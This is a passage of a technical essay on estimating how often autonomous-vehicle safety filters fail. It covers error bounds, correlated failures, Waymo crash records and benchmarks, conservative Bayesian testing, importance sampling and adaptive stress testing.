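Filters that test proposals one at a time can easily violate this condition. Suppose each test wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. A policy that tries ten unsafe actions then has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one accepted, and a policy that tries fifty has a 92 percent chance. This is why εₜ covers the whole set of allowed actions. If a fixed calculation guarantees that this set contains only safe actions, εₜ is zero.

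The paper also proves a limit that no filter can avoid. Suppose the sensors may not reveal whether a child is standing behind a parked van, and keeping speed is safe only if no child is there. Let α be the probability that the filter allows the car to keep its speed when there is a child, and β the probability that it blocks this when there isn't. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where δ measures how well the observations distinguish the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ is 0, a filter with an α of one in a million has to slow the car almost every time. Better software can't change this, but a better view of the pavement could.

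### Small errors over an hour

Suppose Γ is 10⁻⁶ and η is 10⁻⁷ for an hour of driving, and the filter acts ten times per second. The hour then has 36,000 steps.

| Error probability per step, εₜ | Sum over the hour | Bound on failure in the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 | None, since the sum exceeds 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.036 | 3.6 percent |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00036 | 3.6 in 10,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 in a million |

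The sum grows with the number of steps, like the earlier bounds for random behaviour. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) makes the related point that a high probability of safety at each instant is a much weaker guarantee than a high probability of safety throughout a mission.

The sum can also overstate the risk, because errors often come in runs. If each fault lasts five seconds, 50 wrong steps make up one fault, and an error rate of 10⁻⁶ per step means about 0.0007 faults per hour, instead of the 0.036 we get by counting each wrong step as a separate fault. Losing sight of a pedestrian for five seconds is also much more dangerous than losing sight of one for a tenth of a second, so engineers should record how long each fault lasts.

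A fixed safety buffer can absorb errors that are always small, but it may not absorb large errors, even if they are rare. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained policies to imitate a barrier filter and then removed the filter. For simple motion, they proved that if a policy never violates the barrier condition by more than ν, the barrier function h never falls below −ν/α, however long the run lasts (α is a constant in the condition). Their bound on collision probability also requires the training states to cover the states that occur in use.

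### When the policy and the filter share a camera

The earlier figure of 10⁻⁸ for two sensors that each miss an obstacle with probability 10⁻⁴ holds only if they fail independently. Suppose the policy and the filter each miss a pedestrian in one of every 10,000 crossings, but they share a camera, and glare that blinds it causes a tenth of each one's misses. Both then miss the pedestrian in at least one of every 100,000 crossings, a thousand times the rate that independence would give. If the camera causes all the misses, the joint probability is 10⁻⁴ and the filter catches none of the pedestrians the policy misses.

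The correct second factor is the probability that the filter misses a pedestrian when the policy has already missed one. Engineers can estimate this by running the filter on recordings in which the policy failed. The filter's miss rate in ordinary driving is a poor guide to its miss rate in these cases.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured this kind of dependence in software agents. Two agents running on the same AI model failed 39.4 and 37.2 percent of their tasks. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6 percent of tasks, but both failed on 36.3 percent. Failures remained strongly linked even when the models came from different companies. These percentages don't apply to cars, but they are a good reason to measure dependence before assuming there is none.

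*Towards Safe World Models* also lists shared training data as a source of common failures. Even with separate cameras, two networks trained on the same recordings could both miss a kind of pedestrian that the recordings don't include.

Bansal and colleagues prove that a filter loses its guarantee if it shares a processing stage with the learned obstacle detector, because one fault there can disable both. They still let the filter use the learned lane detector to ignore obstacles in distant lanes, arguing that neither detector uses the other's output. However, both detectors can use the same sensors, so they may still fail together. The guarantee excludes such joint failures and sensor failures, but an estimate of P(not W) has to include both.

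## Finding how often others break the assumption, and what happens then

The last term in the bound on P(F), which covers broken behaviour assumptions, is the product of two quantities:

**P(F and not A) = P(not A) × P(F | not A)**

The first factor is the probability of a violation, and the second is the probability that a violation leads to a failure. Suppose a car has one injury crash of this kind per million miles. In that distance, it may encounter 100 violations and avoid injury in 99, or encounter ten and avoid injury in nine. An engineer can't use crash reports to distinguish these cases, because the reports leave out violations that hurt nobody. The difference matters because the car that fails in one violation out of ten probably has more to gain from better braking and steering.

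### The Phoenix crash

On 16 November 2026, two driverless Waymo taxis were waiting at an intersection on Van Buren Street in Phoenix when an oncoming SUV hit one of them. Waymo told a local television station that the impact pushed the struck car into the next lane, where it hit the second Waymo, and that the struck car also hit the vehicle behind it. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, collects the local reports. According to one of them, the SUV's driver was in extremely critical condition. Wong (2026) reports in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* that two other people had injuries that were not life-threatening. Police said that speed may have been a factor, but they had no estimate of the SUV's speed and were still investigating.

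Both Waymos were standing still, so neither failed by the standard of passive safety. A filter in the first car would have had to assume that oncoming traffic stays out of its lane, an assumption the SUV broke. A filter in the second would have had to assume that the car next to it moves only under its own power, but the collision moved that car.

### Six ways to break the assumption

In the calculations below, the ego vehicle responds in half a second, and both it and other cars can brake at up to 8 m/s².

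A filter normally relies on the driver behind to stop in time. Shortly before 3 a.m. one day in June 2026, a fast-moving SUV in Scottsdale, Arizona, crossed two lanes and hit the back of a Waymo that had stopped for a red light, according to Waymo's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. The Machine Record reproduces the report. A stopped car can do very little in this position. A driver approaching at 20 m/s can still stop until 25 metres away, so a collision becomes certain only 1.25 seconds before impact. After its response time, the ego vehicle has 0.75 seconds left. If it accelerates at 3 m/s², it moves forward 0.8 metres and lowers the impact speed from 20 to about 18 m/s, possibly while rolling into the junction.

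An oncoming car that crosses the centre line breaks the assumption that drivers keep to their own lanes, and the closing speed is very high. If two cars are each doing 15 m/s and one crosses over when they are 30 metres apart, they meet in about a second. The ego vehicle has half a second to brake, which lowers the closing speed from 30 to about 26 m/s and the impact energy by about a quarter. Swerving as hard as the tyres allow for the same half-second moves it only one metre sideways. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* summarises such a case from Los Angeles in July 2026, again based on Waymo's report to NHTSA. The car hit the pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and ran into the front of a Waymo.

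The ego vehicle has a better chance of avoiding a red-light runner, because it is often still short of the other car's path. Suppose the other car comes from the side at 20 m/s. When it is 25 metres from the ego vehicle's path, it is too close to stop and will arrive in 1.25 seconds. An ego vehicle doing 10 m/s needs about 11 metres to stop, so it can brake if it is farther than that from the other car's path. If it is less than about 6 metres away, it can hold its speed and get across in time (assuming it is 4.5 metres long and the other car's path is 2 metres wide). Between those distances, neither braking nor holding its speed is enough. A car waiting at the line can avoid the problem by checking the cross traffic before it sets off on green.

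Wrong-way drivers break the assumption about the direction of traffic. On a straight road, there may be time to move over. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the ego vehicle detects the other one 200 metres away, it has five seconds. Braking gently to a stop takes 4.5 seconds and leaves it in the other car's path, while a smooth lane change takes just over three. A Waymo in Los Angeles had much less room in September 2026, when a fast SUV crossed three lanes at an intersection and drove towards it against traffic. According to Waymo's report, also reproduced by The Machine Record, the Waymo had begun to slow when the SUV hit it head-on and pushed it backwards into a streetlight.

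A vehicle thrown sideways by another crash breaks even an assumption that allows for every manoeuvre a driver could physically make. In Tempe, Arizona, in January 2026, a driver ran a red light and hit a car that had a green light, and the collision pushed both cars into two Waymos, according to the preliminary police account in FOX 10 Phoenix's *2 Waymo's involved in multi-vehicle collision in Tempe, suspected DUI driver arrested*. Waymo described a similar case from December 2024 in a report to the California DMV. An SUV ran a red light in Los Angeles, hit one car and then hit a Waymo at the front of the queue. A waiting car could pull aside or reverse only if it had left room, and it wouldn't know which way to go until the other vehicles had collided.

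Finally, someone may try to hit the car, which breaks the assumption that other people are trying to avoid a collision. In one crash that Waymo reported to NHTSA, an SUV cut in front of a Waymo, which stopped. The SUV then backed into it, pulled forward and backed into it again. Stopping, the usual fallback, made the Waymo easy to hit, whereas reversing might have helped if the road behind was clear. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) found only this one apparently deliberate case among 78 crashes. But the past frequency of deliberate attacks is a poor guide to their future frequency, because people may attempt more of them if they learn that such attacks work.

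### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its non-freeway crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The expected numbers in the table are for average human drivers covering the same distance. The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

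| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 13 | 286 |

The reductions are 95 percent for serious injuries, 82 percent for all injuries and 82 percent for crashes with any airbag deployment. The 95 percent figure is based on only three serious crashes, though. Three other crashes, on Venice Boulevard, in Los Angeles in September and in Phoenix, happened after June, and early reports of each mention a serious or life-threatening injury. If police records confirm those injuries, a later edition of the table could include at least six serious crashes. Six over the same distance would still be about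 90 percent below the benchmark.

Human crash rates may not be a good way to predict how often other drivers will cause trouble in a new city. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, yet Waymo's own rate is slightly lower in San Francisco (0.67) than in Los Angeles (0.86). Waymo acknowledges that differences in how people report crashes may explain part of this.

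The record reflects the performance of a whole system, including sensors, route planning, remote assistance and many versions of the software. It isn't a test of any of the published filters described earlier, and it can't show how much of the reduction a filter would account for. It also has no stated behaviour assumption, so anyone who wants to count violations has to choose one and go through the crashes individually.

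### Who hit whom

Two groups have done something close to this. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025, covering all operators of automated vehicles. The automated vehicle was stationary in about 60 percent of the crashes that happened with the automation engaged. In 97 percent of rear-end crashes, the other vehicle ran into the automated one. Many of these were minor bumps, since operators had to report even slight damage for most of that period.

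Understanding AI's review covers more serious crashes, those with an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| An oncoming vehicle crossed into the Waymo's lane | 4 |
| A car or bicycle hit the Waymo from the side at an intersection | 3 |
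| A car turned left across the Waymo's path | 3 |
| A vehicle hit the Waymo after colliding with another | 2 |
| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear | 4 |

Another road user ran into the Waymo in 72 of the 78 crashes, or 92 percent. The Waymo was clearly stationary in at least 41, or 53 percent. An earlier review by the same outlet covered 45 crashes from February to August 2025, and the Waymo wasn't moving in 24 of them, also 53 percent, according to Futurism's *Wreck Less*. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* describes the clearest case of a fault in the Waymo itself during that period, a front wheel that came off. A crash like that belongs in P(not W), with the machine's own faults.

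If 92 percent also holds for the whole record, there were about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles in which other people ran into Waymos. That is a fair first estimate of P(F and not A) per mile for injuries, though probably a little high, because not every driver who hits a Waymo from behind has broken a reasonable assumption. In one of the 48 cases, the Waymo had stopped because it detected an emergency vehicle that may not have existed, and at least one other Waymo was standing in a no-stopping zone.

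The descriptions also come from the operators. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read the operators' narratives and decide which vehicle ran into the other. The recorded damage indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only 7 of them. A human reader relying on the same texts could easily make similar mistakes. Jang therefore used the recorded contact areas to study the more severe rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024. For every 100 crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one from behind, there were about 12 in which the automated vehicle hit another from behind, compared with 100 for human drivers. So the general pattern holds without the narratives, but the automated vehicle's share of the blame is somewhat larger than in NHTSA's count.

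### Objections to the benchmarks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower than the human rate for all such crashes and 81 percent lower for injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate.

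The IIHS result for injuries is very close to Waymo's 82 percent, which is good evidence that the reduction is real. The result for San Francisco differs from Waymo's figure of 90 percent for injury crashes there. The two cover different outcomes and periods, so they don't contradict each other, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on which crashes are counted. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out more generally that dividing by miles doesn't make a comparison valid unless the roads, places and operating conditions also match.

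Waymo raises the injury crash benchmark for human drivers to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. The adjustment uses a national estimate, so it may be wrong for a particular city, but most of the difference remains without it.

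Empty cars lower the injury rate for driverless vehicles because they have no passengers to injure. Jang found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved an automated vehicle with nobody inside. Among the more severe crashes, 28 percent of those with driverless vehicles caused an injury, compared with 66 percent of those with human drivers. When Jang looked only at occupied driverless vehicles, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good defence of the overall result, but an estimate of the risk to passengers should still adjust for how often the car is empty.

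Nobody can yet say much about deaths. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would have to drive a billion miles first. About 36,640 people died on US roads last year, and Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 271 million average miles would involve about three deaths. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would barely be distinguishable from luck. Waymo's record includes at least one death if we count regardless of fault. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, was thrown in front of another car and died.

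Serious crashes are so rare that researchers disagree about them too. The group Impact NYC reported that Waymos have a significantly higher rate of crashes with serious injury or death than New York's existing for-hire cars. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says this is wrong. Waymo's own count includes only three serious crashes, so reclassifying a few cases could change the rate a great deal. Waymo also treats a crash as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the police report by publication.

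### Avoiding or softening a crash that someone else starts

We can also roughly estimate the second factor, P(F | not A), from the crash record. When two human-driven cars collide, usually only one driver started it, but the benchmark counts both cars. So about half the cars it counts in two-car crashes had drivers who did nothing to start the crash. We would therefore expect a car that never starts a crash, but is no better than people at avoiding those that others start, to crash at roughly half the benchmark rate.

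| Crash type | Outcome | Human benchmark | Half the benchmark | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Injury | 404 | 202 | 15 |
| Side by side | Injury | 68 | 34 | 12 |
| Front to rear | Injury | 169 | 85 | 88 |
| Head-on | Airbag | 13 | 7 | 9 |

At intersections, Waymos had 93 percent fewer injury crashes than half the benchmark, so they seem to avoid nearly all the crashes that other drivers start there. There is no sign that they avoid front-to-rear crashes. The same seems true of head-on crashes, though nine crashes are too few to be sure. This matches the earlier calculations, in which a red-light runner often left time to brake, while a stationary car about to be hit from behind could do almost nothing.

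The estimate has weaknesses. If Waymos choose easier routes or meet fewer bad drivers, their low numbers at intersections come partly from the first factor. The front-to-rear result may also be too pessimistic, because in the wider set of police-reportable crashes through 2024, other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymos about 40 percent less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars.

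Simulation can separate the two factors because every run starts with a violation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Only the second result is relevant to P(F | not A), and it gives a failure probability of 18 percent.

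That 18 percent applies to situations that led to fatal crashes with a human driver. Most violations are much milder, so the failure probability over all of them should be far lower. But Waymo was testing its own software, and any such simulation depends on a guess about how the other driver would have reacted to a car that behaved differently. Waymo's newer collision-avoidance tests compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is already watching the hazard. This is a stricter standard than the crash benchmark, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. The comparison shows whether a good driver would have done better, but estimating the residual failure probability still requires the share of conflicts that end in a crash.

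Even when a crash is unavoidable, braking can make it much less harmful. On 23 January 2026, a child stepped into the street from behind an SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. At 6 mph a car has about an eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 17 mph.

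By Waymo's figures, the car braked from 17 to 6 mph, which takes the same distance as stopping from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. If the car had been going one or two miles per hour slower, the same braking would have stopped it before the point of impact. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigators, places the crash in a school zone. According to Understanding AI, it happened during the school's drop-off time, 40 feet beyond a stretch with a 15 mph limit. A child running out from behind a parked car may break the filter's behaviour assumption, but a car that slows down near a school at that hour can often still avoid the harm.

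In Jang's data, automated vehicles often appear to have stopped before impact, so they added no speed of their own to the collision. In crashes where two vehicles were crossing an intersection on straight paths, the automated vehicle was stationary at impact in 20 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for human-driven vehicles in the same position. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the figures were 65 and 6 percent. Some of these vehicles may have stopped for reasons other than avoiding a crash, such as letting a passenger out, so the figures don't measure successful braking alone.

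Stopping can also create danger. In October 2025, a routing error took a Waymo onto the US 101 freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it wasn't qualified to drive. It stopped in the right lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp. Over the next two minutes, four vehicles got around it safely, but a fifth, an SUV, hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The SUV's driver made the final mistake, but would have had no reason to swerve without the Waymo there. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes this crash because it covers only surface-street crashes in which something touches the Waymo.

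## Testing for rare failures and adding the parts into one figure

The most direct way to estimate a residual failure probability is to drive the car and count the failures. This requires no proof and no assumptions about how other agents behave, but it takes far too long when failures are very rare.

### The rule of three

In an earlier example, a million hours without a fatal accident ruled out only rates above about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 95 percent confidence. In general, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 5 percent, n failure-free hours rule out only failure rates above

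**3/n per hour**

To show with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, the car would need three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would take 34 years to log them. The upper bound on the rate is 3/n after n hours without a failure, but it rises to 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two. The often-quoted figure of thirty billion miles for this target, from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, corresponds to one billion hours at 30 mph, which would support a limit of only 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour if no failures occurred.

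*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to demonstrate their reliability. Fleets have grown much larger since then, but not enough to demonstrate a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come to about 9 million hours at 30 mph. Even with no failures in that time, they would support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

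Software updates make the problem worse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that after changing a single line of the planning code, engineers would have to start the count again, because the change may have introduced a new failure. This is logically correct but wasteful, because two versions usually share most of their code and may share the same safety filter, so the old record should still provide some evidence about the new version.

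### Combining a proof with test miles

Bayesian statistics offers a way to use such knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the car's possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But when a test produces few or no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which nobody can fully justify.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal ε. Among all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

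Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most p, and the car has driven n miles without a failure. The worst prior then allows only two rates. With probability θ the car only just meets the design goal ε, and otherwise its rate is just above p. A rate far above p would be less worrying, because a clean record would soon rule it out. Bayes' theorem gives

**confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]**

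For 95 percent confidence, this requires about ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε) miles.

Zhao and colleagues apply the conservative method to the claim that an automated car causes no more deaths per mile than American drivers did in 2013, when the rate was 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The design goal is a rate a hundred times lower. If the developer has 90 percent prior confidence that the car meets this goal, the car must drive 69 million miles without a death to support the claim, compared with 275 million under the rule of three. With only 10 percent prior confidence, it must drive 476 million, so the method gives no advantage to a developer with weak prior evidence.

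A safety filter is a natural source of prior confidence because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, safety subsystems can be simple enough to verify by conventional means even when the driving software is not. But to be 90 percent confident in a limit on all deaths, the assessor also needs evidence about the filter's faults and about other drivers. The method can't support any claim stricter than the design goal, however far the car drives, because the assessor never stated a belief about lower rates.

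By the formula that Zhao and colleagues give for this case, a single death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Under the worst prior after a death, a car that meets the goal is almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate they allow. A death would be very surprising for such a car, so it is strong evidence against the claim that the car meets the goal.

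### What survives a software update

The same method can carry evidence over to a new version. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues find that the new version then needs

- no further miles if φ is 100 percent
- about 19 million if φ is 99 percent
- about 170 million if φ is 80 percent

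The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from the start, because the assessor had 90 percent confidence that the old version met its design goal but has stated no such confidence about the new one. In the worst case, the old version was excellent and the new one is slightly over the limit, and the old version's clean record can't rule this out. Beyond a certain point, a longer record for the old version even increases the number of miles the new one needs, because it makes this case more plausible.

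The same question arises when a system's surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the example of a car that has driven through the winter and continues into the summer with the same software. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In this case, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the remaining doubt is about whether summer is more dangerous.

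These results suggest that an old record usually still provides some evidence after an update, but much less than its length implies. Engineers can reduce the loss by keeping a separate record for each part of the estimate. For example, how often lead cars brake harder than 8 m/s² depends mainly on other drivers, so a count of those events should remain much more useful after a software update than a crash record does, unless the new policy's driving provokes more hard braking.

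### Making rare failures common in simulation

Plain sampling is slow, even with a simulator running day and night on many computers. If a failure has probability p per run, the relative error (the standard error divided by p) after n runs is about 1/√(np). An error of 10 percent requires np = 100, which means observing about 100 failures. For p = 10⁻⁶, this takes about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous events more common and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of a run x under realistic conditions and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. Each failure counts with the weight

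**w(x) = p(x)/q(x)**

and the estimate is the sum of the weights of all failed runs, divided by the number of runs. On average this equals the true failure probability, provided that q makes every possible failure at least possible.

Suppose a lead car brakes extremely hard in one run out of 10,000, and the ego vehicle hits it in 1 percent of those runs. The failure probability is then 10⁻⁶. An altered simulation makes the lead car brake that hard in half of the runs, so each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, the simulation will produce about 10,000 extreme stops and 100 crashes, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000 = 10⁻⁶, with a relative error of 10 percent. Plain sampling would need 100 million runs, 5,000 times as many, for the same relative error.

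The estimate can be badly wrong if the engineer overlooks a danger. Suppose that wrong-way drivers cause another failure per million runs and the altered simulation doesn't make such drivers more common. The true failure probability is then 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 99 out of 100 such experiments, the 20,000 runs will contain no crash with a wrong-way driver, and the estimate will be about 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with an apparent error of only 10 percent. In the remaining experiment, one such crash will appear with a weight of about 2 and push the estimate up to roughly 10⁻⁴, which is why the average over many experiments is still correct.

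Much recent work therefore concerns how to choose q. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a fast approximation of a slow simulator to find where failures are likely. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of sampling distributions, which helps when a system can fail in several ways. In its numerical examples, the estimates were accurate for failure probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error bound holds for a finite number of samples, which matters for safety claims because they must be based on finitely many tests.

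Testers can also use recorded traffic to choose which dangers to include. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) select test cases from a very large study of everyday driving so that the selection resembles real traffic and includes its rare, high-risk situations.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for dangers that the engineer might have overlooked. In the version by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, a reinforcement-learning agent controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as the movements of other aircraft, and tries to make the tested system fail. Its reward has three parts:

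- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty equal to the closest distance if it doesn't
- the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, added up over the run

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so including it leads the agent to choose likely disturbances over unlikely ones. Without it, the agent could make another car swerve into the ego vehicle at the last moment. Designers would learn very little from that failure, which is nearly always available.

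Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on a prototype of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for airliners. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain random sampling found none. The search agent chose the pilots' movements to cause near mid-air collisions, so the 18 percent is not a failure probability. Adaptive stress testing finds failures for designers to fix and can show which events importance sampling should make more common, but it doesn't estimate how often failures happen.

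*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and replaced the original tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found more probable failures with less computation.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues combined such a trained opponent with importance sampling. The opponent is hard to train because almost everything in a driving simulation is uneventful, so the few informative moments get lost. They therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data. In one experiment, this eliminated 99.3 percent of all time steps, and the opponent then learned to cause crashes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had failed from the start.

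In the main test, the surrounding cars drove normally most of the time, but selected ones occasionally made a hostile move with a learned probability. On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 0.32 percent of these runs, about 20,000 times the rate in normal traffic. After the runs were weighted to correct for the added hostile moves, the estimated crash rate agreed with the estimate from normal traffic. Measuring that rate to within 30 percent took 91,000 runs instead of 190 million, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. Across all the experiments, the method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than plain sampling.

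Feng and colleagues also found that when the opponent trained on data from its own latest behaviour, as many learning methods do, it caused more and more crashes, but the weighted estimate was too low. An opponent that gets very good at causing one kind of crash may rarely produce the others, as with the wrong-way drivers in the earlier example. A high crash rate in an adversarial test is therefore not evidence that the estimate is right.

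Members of the same group have since turned the method into a proposal for independent testing. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage driving test that requires no access to the car's software. The car first faces set situations of graded difficulty, then drives through adversarial traffic so that testers can measure its crash rate. In *Part II* (2026), the same researchers applied both stages to Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware passed 6 of 14 set situations and crashed about three times per thousand simulated miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The test also revealed that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

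### Whether a simulator stays valid for a new policy

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised a serious objection to all such figures in 2017. A simulator validated on one driving policy may be inaccurate for another. Suppose that a simulator predicts the accident probability of one policy to within 10⁻⁹. Engineers then install a new policy that, with probability 10⁻⁸, causes an accident by doing something strange that confuses human drivers. The old policy never did this, so the validation provides no evidence about whether simulated drivers react to it as real ones would. The simulator's estimate for the new policy could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

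One reply is to compare the simulator with real accident records. In the traffic that Liu and colleagues simulated, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 per million miles in five years of Michigan data. The mix of crash types was also similar to that in Ann Arbor. This is good evidence that the simulator reproduces ordinary traffic among human drivers, but it doesn't answer the objection, which concerns how people react to a machine that drives differently.

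A second reply is to make the simulated drivers respond to the tested car. In the framework of Liu and colleagues, a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause the driver behind to crash, and the test counts that crash. This is much better than replaying recorded trajectories, in which the driver behind would carry on as recorded. But the simulated drivers learned their reactions from human traffic, so they may respond wrongly to behaviour that no human driver shows. Driving a real car on a test track among virtual vehicles, as both groups of experiments did, removes errors in the model of the car but not in the model of the people.

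A more convincing reply is to use the simulator only for estimates that need less accuracy. Autoware's crash rate was so high that even a tenfold error would leave it about 100 times worse than a human driver. Simulation can therefore show that a car is unsafe much more easily than it can show a rate of 10⁻⁹. It is also well suited to estimating the chance that a broken behaviour assumption leads to harm. If that chance is about 2 percent, an error of half a percentage point is tolerable. A strange policy might still provoke more violations of the assumption, which engineers can only discover by counting violations in real traffic.

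### Near misses in aviation

Aviation engineers have long used this method to estimate how often aircraft collision avoidance systems fail. When two aircraft get too close, the system tells the pilots to climb or descend. Engineers test it on an encounter model, a probability distribution over the ways two aircraft approach each other. Lee and colleagues used one from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, based on radar data covering all US airspace. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, which is called a near mid-air collision. These near misses are more common than collisions, so they are easier to measure.

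The usual summary figure is the risk ratio:

**risk ratio = P(near miss with the system) / P(near miss without it)**

Suppose 1 percent of encounters would end in a near miss without the system and 0.1 percent do with it. The risk ratio is then 0.1. To get an hourly rate, engineers multiply the near-miss probability by the number of encounters per hour. The ratio is less sensitive than the rate to errors in the encounter model. If the model contains twice as many dangerous encounters as it should, both probabilities may double while their ratio stays the same.

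Engineers can also compare two systems on the same encounters. These results, which Lee and colleagues cite from studies at Lincoln Laboratory, compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system that it is meant to replace:

| Encounter set | Number of encounters | Near-miss probability, TCAS | Near-miss probability, ACAS X | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.18 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.80 |
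| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.36 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.63 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.83 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.11 × 10⁻² | 1.87 × 10⁻² | 0.46 |

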